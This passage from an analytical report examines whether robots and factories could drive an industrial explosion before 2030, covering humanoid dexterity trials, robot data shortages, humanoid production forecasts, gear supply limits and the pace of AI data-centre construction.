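Brooks also pointed to the roboticist Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympics", a set of household tasks that Holson thought current methods couldn't manage. Physical Intelligence attempted them within months and reports an average success rate of 52%, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks. Its robots spread peanut butter, used keys and turned socks right side out with only cameras and pincer grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then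 Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

This is strong evidence that robots can do many dexterous tasks without touch at least some of the time, but it doesn't show whether they can do them reliably. Physical Intelligence had not tried to maximize its success rate, but no factory could use a robot that fails half the time. Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That now looks too pessimistic, though none of the trials above has yet shown a profit.

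Touch sensors are also improving. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Figure 03's hands have tactile sensors and cameras in the palms. Durability may be as big a problem as sensitivity. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW was the forearm, which packs wrist motors and electronics into a small space.

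### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but expects it to take a long time. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset contained about one year of experience.

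Since then, the gap has narrowed only slightly. Kadam and Parsa list a model trained on about 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of robot data. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 2042. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording around the clock could collect that much in a year, but manufacturers worldwide made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The robots would also need varied work, because a model learns very little from a million recordings of the same weld.

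Goldberg doubts that other sources can fill the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking, and Figure's robot climbed real stairs using a controller trained only in simulation. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny changes in shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from it.

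Experiments with VLAs partly support him. When Physical Intelligence tested which data helped π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, data from other robots and places mattered a lot, while web data had no statistically significant effect on overall success. In the Humanoid Olympics, a version without robot pretraining failed every task. Another developer found steady gains as it increased robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

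But 100,000 years is probably far more than robots need. A person can learn a new factory job in days or weeks, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need much less data than today's models. And a factory doesn't need robots that can do everything. If an industrial complex had 5,000 different tasks and each needed 100 hours of recordings, 250 operators could record them all in a year. That would cost little compared with the complex itself. The 100-hour figure is uncertain, because 10 hours weren't enough for one packing job and nobody knows how many more it would have taken.

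Goldberg proposes combining AI with conventional engineering, putting robots to work on narrow jobs and using the data they record to train them for related ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. Its robots still drop a package a few times an hour and need human help when that happens. This approach could produce very good specialised robots before 2030, but it expands slowly to new tasks.

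### What robots would have to achieve for the start threshold

AGIBOT has proposed measuring robot labour by useful work instead of shipments. The measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without help and by their output relative to a person (O'Shei, 2026, *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*). By this measure, 5,000 robots working 20 hours a day at 80% of human speed would do the work of 10,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

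The start threshold also allows almost no human labour. Binder considers an economy that still needs people for one task in 20, and 5% is a reasonable limit here too. If an assist takes 30 seconds, a robot would have to do ten minutes' worth of human work between assists to stay within that limit. PhAIL's best model managed 12 seconds' worth, so that figure would have to rise 50-fold.

Specialised robots may already meet this standard. DYNA-1 failed about once in 167 attempts. If each attempt replaced 30 seconds of human work, it replaced more than 80 minutes of work between failures, on average. But mistakes matter more when assembling a robot than when repeating a single job, because one loose connector can spoil the whole machine.

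| Robot or requirement | Success rate | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, Humanoid Olympics | 52% | 2 |
| Siemens packing trial | At most 57% | At most 2.3 |
| Figure 02's target at BMW | Over 99% | Over 100 |
| DYNA-1 | 99.4% | 167 |
| Each step of a 1,000-step assembly, for 80% of products to be faultless | 99.98% | About 4,500 |

The last row uses 80% because slightly more than that share of Figure's new robots pass their final tests on the first try. The number of steps is only an illustration, and robots that noticed and fixed their own mistakes could get by with a lower success rate. Without that ability, even DYNA-1's failure rate would have to halve almost five times. At one halving every six months, this would take until about April 2029, leaving eight months before 2030 to staff a complex with the improved robots.

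No one has published a good long-run measure of robot reliability, so the pace of improvement is uncertain, but recent results are encouraging. Physical Intelligence's last three models each brought clear gains in speed and reliability, according to one of its partners, though people still help the robots remotely. Designers could also make the robots' work easier. Ben Armstrong, a manufacturing researcher at MIT, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. A complex built around robots from the start could use simple machines for most steps, and a robot designed for automated assembly might have far fewer cables to thread.

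Construction and maintenance would be harder to simplify, because a building site changes every day and a broken machine may have a fault that no robot has encountered before. Current VLAs handle unexpected situations like these worst, and none of the trials above included either kind of work.

If robot learning continues at its recent pace, automated assembly lines with a few human helpers look likely before 2030, but a complex that also builds and repairs its own factories does not. An AI that could replace human researchers in 2027 might change this by designing better training methods and simulations. It would have about two years before 2030 to test them on real machines, fix any failures and install the results across a complex.

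## Epoch AI's study of robot production: how many could be built by 2030

An automated industrial complex would need a lot of robots, and manufacturers currently make very few that could do varied work. Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They assumed human engineers and workers would run the expansion and left out robots that help build robots. Their figures imply that there would be 1.2 to 1.7 million humanoids by the end of 2029 if the breakthrough came at the end of 2027. That would be plenty for one complex, but together they would do the work of less than 1% of the world's industrial workers.

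### Production in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Current demand is also mostly for research and marketing, so it is a poor guide to how many humanoids factory owners would buy. Still, humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at the same stage, and nobody has yet invested much in automated production lines for humanoids.

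Growth has slowed a little in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. It counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling time of about seven months. Comparing the third quarter with the average quarter in the first half gives a doubling time of about eight months.

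Other firms' counts for the first half of 2026 differ a lot. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The uncertainty matters less than it seems, because the gap between these counts equals about six months of growth at the current pace.

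Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing at 5%, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Entertainment, research and recording training data made up more than 60%. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public places, and nearly all factory projects were still trials.

Announced capacity is a poor guide to how many robots a company makes.

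| Company | Announced capacity or target | Robots made or shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics | 10,000 a year at its RoboFab plant | 150–500 a year |
| UBTECH | 10,000 a year at its Liuzhou plant | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026, then about 3,200 in the third quarter |
| Figure | One an hour, or 8,800 a year if the line never stopped | A few hundred at most in 2025 |

The RoboFab figures come from Denain and Rivière, and Figure's shipment numbers come from Fortune (2026). UBTECH's third-quarter figure is calculated from its 19.8% market share. UBTECH expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots this year, up from an earlier target of 2,000–3,000. However, some of its recent growth came from new models that greet and entertain visitors.

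AGIBOT, the largest manufacturer, had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its market share implies that it shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half. Growth now depends partly on smaller companies catching up.

### What a humanoid costs

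AGIBOT earned almost $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, which works out to about $31,000 per robot. The average price is probably lower, since the company also sells other products and services. Even $31,000 is well below the $100,000 that Forethought used in its payback calculation, although many of AGIBOT's robots are small models for entertainment.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumes costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels. Going from 54,000 humanoids a year to 1.2 million takes 4.5 doublings, which would cut the cost of a robot from $31,000 to about $11,000. A robot at that price that ran continuously for three years would cost about 43 cents an hour, plus maintenance and electricity. Todd thought in early 2025 that running the AI might initially cost as much as $10 an hour, but that this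 would fall to about 37 cents in three years if AI algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a less steep fall in prices. It expects Chinese companies to sell 446,000 humanoids for $15 billion in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That is an average of about $34,000 each, perhaps because customers will buy more large factory models. Forecasters on the site Metaculus are more optimistic about cheap robots. In July 2026, they gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030.

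Even $34,000 would be cheap for a robot that could do a factory worker's job around the clock. Price is therefore unlikely to hold back an industrial explosion before 2030 if robots become good enough to start one.

### How fast wartime factories expanded

A robot that could do most manual work would cause a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in demand that pushes producers to expand as fast as they can. Denain and Rivière looked at how earlier demand shocks changed production growth. In this table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

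| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

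They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. To turn a speed-up s into a doubling time, multiply it by the old yearly multiplier M and use

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln(s × M) months.

Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so the annual multiplier, M, is 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3. A speed-up of 1.4 raises M to 3.2 and cuts the doubling time to about seven months. A speed-up of 2.2 raises it to 5.1 and cuts the doubling time to about five months. Denain and Rivière give a range of five to eight months.

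For humanoids, Epoch AI assumes the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making 200,000 a year. The latest shipments fit this well, since growth from the third quarter's pace with a nine-month doubling time would give about 230,000 a year by then. The shock then raises the yearly growth multiplier from 2.5 to between 3.5 and 5.5. Production would reach 2.5 to 6 million a year after two years, at the end of 2029, and roughly 10 to 30 million a year after three.

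The wartime record doesn't justify the top of that range, because a multiplier of 5.5 is larger than any in the table. Even synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and had huge government support, had a multiplier of only 4.65. At that pace, humanoid production would reach 4.3 million a year by the end of 2029.

Demand for robot workers could be stronger than in any of these shocks, since a useful robot might repay its cost in months. But wartime governments could order car companies to stop making cars, and those governments paid for the new factories. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether the comparison is optimistic or pessimistic for robots.

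### Time to build the factories

Production can't rise far above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money isn't a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual there. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years, so one started after a shock at the end of 2027 would make few robots before 2030.

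Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric car production. Conversion would save less time in China, where companies can build a new plant almost as quickly.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, if each square foot produced 0.09 humanoids a year. The 70,000-square-foot RoboFab would reach that rate at 60% of its target output, and car factories make about as many cars per square foot. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But at RoboFab's actual output, the same number of robots would need 12 to 40 times as much space. The estimate therefore depends on humanoid factories matching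 car factories' output per square foot, which none has yet done.

### The supply of precision gears

A reducer is a set of gears that slows a motor's fast spin and increases its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's current output of each component by the number in a typical humanoid.

| Component | Humanoids a year if robots got the whole supply |
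|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint positions | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough that they would not limit production. The real limits are lower than those in the table because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers.

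If humanoid production doubled every nine months, it would reach 500,000 a year at the end of 2028, so manufacturers have about two years to expand the supply of reducer gears. Current expansion plans suggest that reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Making reducers requires accurate machining, but not the clean rooms and extreme precision of chip factories.

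Better hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (motors with their gears) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. Fingers use smaller gears than hips and knees, so existing factories might not be able to make them. Companies could avoid the problem by using simple grippers, which have already worked on many of the tasks robots have learned.

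All these limits are rough, because humanoids have no standard list of parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls demand estimates for robot components "inherently speculative". Designs are also changing. Machinery Market reports that most humanoid joints use strain wave or planetary gears and few use cycloidal ones, so manufacturers might fairly easily design around a shortage of cycloidal gears.

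According to Machinery Market, gear makers earned $16 million from humanoids in 2024 and about five times as much in 2025. Manufacturers made over 10,000 robots in 2025, so gear makers earned at most about $8,000 per robot. The industry is still so small that a large order could pay for a lot of new capacity.

### China's share of the supply chain

China makes at least 95% of the world's humanoids by most counts, but its share of the parts varies. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of production capacity at 90% for the permanent magnets in motors, 40% for precision bearings, 40% for position sensors and 30% for the electronics that drive motors. Japan is the second-largest producer of most of these.

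China is the most likely place for a rapid expansion, because a company there can build factories quickly and buy parts nearby. An American complex would probably need Chinese magnets, so an export ban could delay it much longer than a shortage of factory space would. China could more easily replace Japanese gears and bearings, since its own suppliers are already expanding and accept lower profits.

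### How many robots could exist by the end of 2029

In Denain and Rivière's combined scenario for factories and gears, demand surges at the end of 2027, and companies spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler robots.

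The deadline for an industrial explosion before 2030 is a year earlier. Suppose that production follows the nine-month trend during 2028, reaching 500,000 a year, and then grows at a steady rate until the end of 2030. If production at the end of 2030 is P million a year, then at the end of 2029 it is

√(0.5 × P) million a year.

The last column is the total number of humanoids built by then, including about 75,000 by the end of 2026, assuming that none wear out.

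| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Yearly production at the end of 2029 | Humanoids in existence at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 million | 1.2 million | 1.3 million |
| 5 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 million | 2.2 million | 1.7 million |

The number of robots in existence varies much less across the scenarios than the forecasts for 2030 do, because the scenarios differ mostly in the final year. The lowest row is a cautious lower bound. If production simply kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 1.3 million robots a year by the end of 2029.

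If each humanoid replaced four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, 1.7 million humanoids would do the work of 6.8 million people. That is 0.8% of the roughly 900 million people who work in industry worldwide, or about half of the 13 million who work in American manufacturing. A country that gathered most of these robots in one place could staff a very large complex, and 100,000 of them would probably be enough to meet the start threshold.

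Like the robots in *AI 2027*, these would use very little electricity themselves. They could help meet the output threshold only by building power stations and the industries that use the power, and they would have very little time to do it.

A complex could also use robots other than humanoids. If the wartime speed-ups applied to robotic arms, production would reach 1.6 to 3.9 million arms a year by the end of 2029. Factories also already have 5 million industrial robots, which better software might make more useful. Arms could easily matter more than humanoids for assembly work, though they would be much less help on a building site.

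These calculations depend most on the date of the breakthrough. Robots today can't do most manual work, and the recent trials give little reason to expect they will by the end of 2027. If the breakthrough came a year later, new Chinese factories would open only in the second half of 2029, and Western ones after the 2030 deadline.

Without a breakthrough, production might follow market forecasts. IDC (2026) expects humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030. Steady growth from 54,000 in 2026 to that figure would mean about 290,000 shipments in 2029 and about 600,000 humanoids in existence by the end of that year. Market forecasts may well be too low, since recent ones have been. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. According to Counterpoint, those companies had passed that number by September.

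### Why some estimates reach a billion robots a year

Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year is at least 100 times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. He bases it on the weight of the cars made each year. Car companies make about 90 million cars at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If they could turn half of that capacity into robots weighing 80 kg, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion.

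The gap comes from measuring factory output by weight. A kilogram of robot contains many more motors, joints and sensors than a kilogram of car. Building a billion humanoids a year to the design Denain and Rivière studied would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what factories make annually now. Car companies know how to make gears in huge numbers and could probably expand the supply a lot, but Todd's calculation doesn't include the time that would take. He acknowledges that his estimate depends on converting car factories. If production instead started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year.

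A commenter on Todd's post guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 54,000 a year, production would have to double 14 times in 12 months, or once every 26 days. The fastest-growing wartime industry in the table doubled its output 2.2 times a year.

The reader's estimate assumes that superintelligence could learn everything that car and rocket companies know, then plan the conversion of existing factories with almost no mistakes. The first robots could also use cheaper, less precise parts, since they might work slowly, wear out in a year and need to stay plugged into the wall. That is a good reply to the argument about a gear shortage, because Denain and Rivière base their limit on a particular design. But making new tooling, installing it and finding out which parts break would still take time.

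If superintelligence made every step of Denain and Rivière's scenario five times as fast, production would reach 5 to 10 million robots a year about seven months after the shock, which is at most 1% of a billion. Reaching a billion would require most of the car industry to convert as well. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast. Even doubling the speed would make a big difference before 2030, by bringing production of 5 to 10 million a year forward to the middle of 2029.

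At the other extreme, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. Increasing production from 54,000 a year to 100 million a year in that time would mean doubling it every 11 to 22 months. The speaker compares robots to self-driving taxis, which still needed years of factory building and regulatory approval after the technology worked. This is a reasonable guide if companies expand at their usual pace, but permits for public roads are a poor comparison for robots inside a factory that the government wants to succeed.

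The most defensible estimate for 2029 is one to two million humanoids if a breakthrough comes by the end of 2027. A superintelligence that arrived by then could raise the number to several million, or perhaps tens of millions. A billion is very unlikely because it would require a breakthrough in both robots and the machines that make their parts, followed almost immediately by the conversion of a whole industry.

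### Forecasts released with the study

Denain and Rivière worked with Metaculus on a series of ten forecasting questions about robotics. These are the forecasts for other questions that Metaculus lists alongside the series. They are from 5 December 2026, except the one about computers, which is from June.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
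| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| When will robots be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When will robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |

The $500 billion forecast suggests that money could arrive quickly, and that sum would buy 16 million humanoids at $31,000 each. But a project can launch long before it spends most of its budget. A launch in 2030 would also count for this question, even though it would be too late for an industrial explosion before 2030.

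The forecasts about what robots can build are more discouraging. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* concerns a simpler job than assembling a humanoid, because computer parts are standard and mostly click or screw together. Its central date is eight months after the deadline. A complex that expands itself also has to build factories, and forecasters don't expect robots to build even a small house until more than two and a half years after the deadline. Few people have answered the computer or house question, and both forecasts leave a real chance of an earlier date.

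## The AI data-centre boom as a test of physical and political limits

Companies are already doubling the capacity of AI data centres roughly every year, which is about as fast as an industrial explosion would require heavy infrastructure to grow. They would pay a lot to go faster, so the boom is good evidence of how long construction takes when money is plentiful. It also shows how governments and local residents react to rapid industrial growth.

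### How fast the sector is growing

The largest cloud companies spent $241 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure, which is partly a forecast, is $777 billion. In April, Alphabet planned to spend $180–190 billion in 2026 and expected a significant increase in 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. Data centres and their hardware made up 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

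The other growth rates in this table come from Epoch AI, including its *AI chips* page, and from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 | 10 months |
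| Total capacity of data centres designed for AI | Threefold in 18 months | 11 months |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending | 87% in 2026, partly forecast | 13 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% in 2025 | 21 months |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% in 2025 | 4.4 years |

Growth in AI computing power has held up well so far. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030 and expected installed computing power to increase 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that it had tripled in 2025.

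Some of this growth comes from better chips. At the largest sites, computing capacity doubles every seven months and electrical capacity every ten, so each watt must do about 40% more computing every year. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* gives a similar figure of 30–40% for leading chips. Steel mills can't raise their efficiency that quickly, so the ten-month doubling of electrical capacity is the better guide to how fast other industries could grow.

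Even so, data centres alone would not bring the United States to the output threshold. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh worldwide in 2025. If that doubled every year, it would reach 2,400 TWh in 2029. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the country also used 72% of that electricity, its total demand would grow by about 860 TWh in 2029, or roughly 18%, less than half of the 40% required.

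The IEA expects much slower growth. In its central forecast, AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh in 2030, which would take growth of only about 25% a year. That looks too cautious after growth of 50% in 2025, but the agency's reason is that almost everything a data centre needs is in short supply.

### Whether money has shortened the waits

| What data centres need | Typical wait | What extra spending has done so far |
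|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | 5–10 years in the slowest places | Paid for private gas plants that avoid the queue |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Raised orders by 70% in 2025 without ending the shortage |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years | Let developers order before they have customers |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | About 2 years to open a new factory | Raised memory prices about tenfold and started a race to build factories |
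| Skilled workers | 4–5 years to train an electrician | Can move workers between sites, but can't train them much faster |

Memory is the clearest case of a physical limit on the boom. AI chips need a special kind of memory that uses three times as much silicon as the ordinary kind, and the leading systems will contain about seven times as much of it in 2027 as they did in 2023. Manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Prices have risen tenfold, which gives manufacturers a strong incentive to expand, but the IEA reports that the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

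The shortage hasn't stopped growth, though. Analysts think current memory production can support about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 needed about 30 GW. The sector can therefore nearly double once more before memory limits it.

Rich buyers of power equipment mostly get an earlier place in the queue. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The early order helps Microsoft but doesn't increase the total number of turbines.

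More factories would shorten the queue, but slowly. Suppose that turbine makers have N years of orders at their current rate of production, and that production then grows at a continuous rate g. A customer who orders today waits

t = ln(1 + g·N) / g years.

If production doubled every year, the wait for a turbine would fall from five years at current output (N = 5) to 2.2 years. A turbine ordered now would arrive in early 2029, even if manufacturers began this extraordinary expansion immediately. The wait for a transformer would fall from 2.5 years (N = 2.5) to about a year and a half.

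Manufacturers are expanding far more slowly than that. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's report, describes them as cautious about building new factories. They might build more if they thought the boom would last. An industrial explosion would give them a stronger reason to expand than data centres do, so the current waits probably overstate how long a determined country would need. But those waits appeared when data centres took only 1.4% of American GDP. In Binder's simple formula, investors put about 13% of GDP into automated industry, which would need many of the same turbines and transformers.

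Delays in connecting data centres to the grid come mostly from studies, permits and new power lines. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't always get it to them. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them.

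Private power plants are a partial way around the queue. Developers have proposed 70 GW of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 GW was under construction this spring. With no grid to fall back on, these plants also need spare capacity, which makes the turbine shortage worse. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30–70% more generation than a data centre uses, so a 1.2 GW site would need about 1.6 to 2 GW.

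Martucci (2026) says in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that labour shortages now threaten even the big technology companies' projects. Data-centre construction would be an obvious place to try Forethought's idea that AI could coach inexperienced people through skilled manual work, since the developers include the companies with the best AI. If coaching worked as well as Forethought hopes, the shortage of electricians should start to ease.

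Martucci also reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned data-centre capacity to come online. In a sector that doubles every 11 months, that shortfall is equivalent to a delay of only 8 to 11 months. A delay of that length would still be serious for an industrial explosion before 2030.

### Abilene, from groundbreaking to full power

The main site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, is in Abilene, Texas. It will use 1.2 GW, about as much as 313,000 American homes at peak demand. The developer, Crusoe, broke ground in June 2024. When it started a second, larger phase in March 2025, it hoped to power up the whole campus by mid-2026.

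| Date | Months since groundbreaking | Power capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0 | None |
| April 2026 | 22 | 0.3 GW |
| Late May 2026 (forecast) | 23 | 0.6 GW |
| Last quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 28–30 | 1.2 GW |

The capacities and forecasts are estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI halved its April figure after Oracle, the site's operator, revealed how much capacity was operating. Still, the whole project seems to have taken nearly two and a half years, with gas turbines on site to supplement the grid.

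Binder's model uses the average delay between spending money and getting output, which he thinks could be about four to six months. At Abilene, if Crusoe spread its spending evenly over each phase, the average delay between spending on the buildings and starting up the capacity it paid for was about nine months. If spending was even across the whole project instead, the delay was about 11 months, roughly twice what Binder allows.

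Including the servers cuts the average delay for the whole site to only five to six months, if they account for two-thirds of the cost and arrive three months before they start running. This is at the top of his range, so his assumption isn't absurd even with human builders. But a data centre is an unusually favourable case, because most of its value is in chips that other factories have already made. A steel mill has much more of its value in structures and heavy equipment that builders assemble on site.

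Robots could shorten construction by working all night. If they worked three times as many hours as Crusoe's crews and labour was the only constraint, they would finish in about ten months, and the average delay for the buildings would fall to three or four months. Every delivery would have to speed up too. Fitting out a finished building is also slow. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between completing the roof and starting operation when it has no better information.

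Epoch AI's tracked projects take from just over a year to 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt (2026). Developers don't seem to be planning to build much faster. Five other large Stargate sites were under construction in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected each to reach full power in the last quarter of 2028, at least 29 months later.

At Abilene's pace, an industrial complex would have to break ground by about July 2027 to be fully running by the end of 2029. If a quarter of full capacity were enough, which Abilene reached after 22 months, construction could start in early 2028. Converting existing factories would allow a later start, but a project that waits for superintelligence in 2028 and then builds on empty land would probably miss the deadline.

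### Doubling inside a much larger economy

The boom is strong evidence that heavy infrastructure can double in a year. Companies have doubled theirs while paying for land, cooling, power and some of the most complicated products in the world.

The data-centre boom is much weaker evidence that a whole economy could expand as quickly. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, so they could draw equipment and workers from the rest of the economy, as the makers of solar panels and smartphones did. An automated economy would also have to expand turbine and transformer manufacturing, which has been slow to grow.

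Data centres also don't make more data centres, so the money for new ones comes from customers, lenders and the profits of older businesses. Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of the biggest companies would be spending more on capital projects than their operations bring in. It concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But analysts expect capital spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027, according to Vanguard's figures. A boom that depends on investors' confidence can stop quickly if revenue disappoints, whereas robots that made more robots would give their owners a reason to keep building.

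### Local opposition

Opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to the IEA. Lordstown, Ohio, which already hosts a Stargate site, has banned future data centres. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, are fighting another Stargate site.

So far, opposition has mostly affected where companies build. At least 37 American states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, and the federal government has tried to speed up permits. A developer rejected by one town can usually find another, though moving takes months. Automated factories might face stronger resistance, since they would bring more noise and traffic than data centres and hardly any permanent jobs. But a government that wanted one could choose a remote site or use land it already owned. Local opposition could easily delay a particular complex past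 2029, but it probably wouldn't stop a country from building one.

### Export controls on chips and minerals

On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

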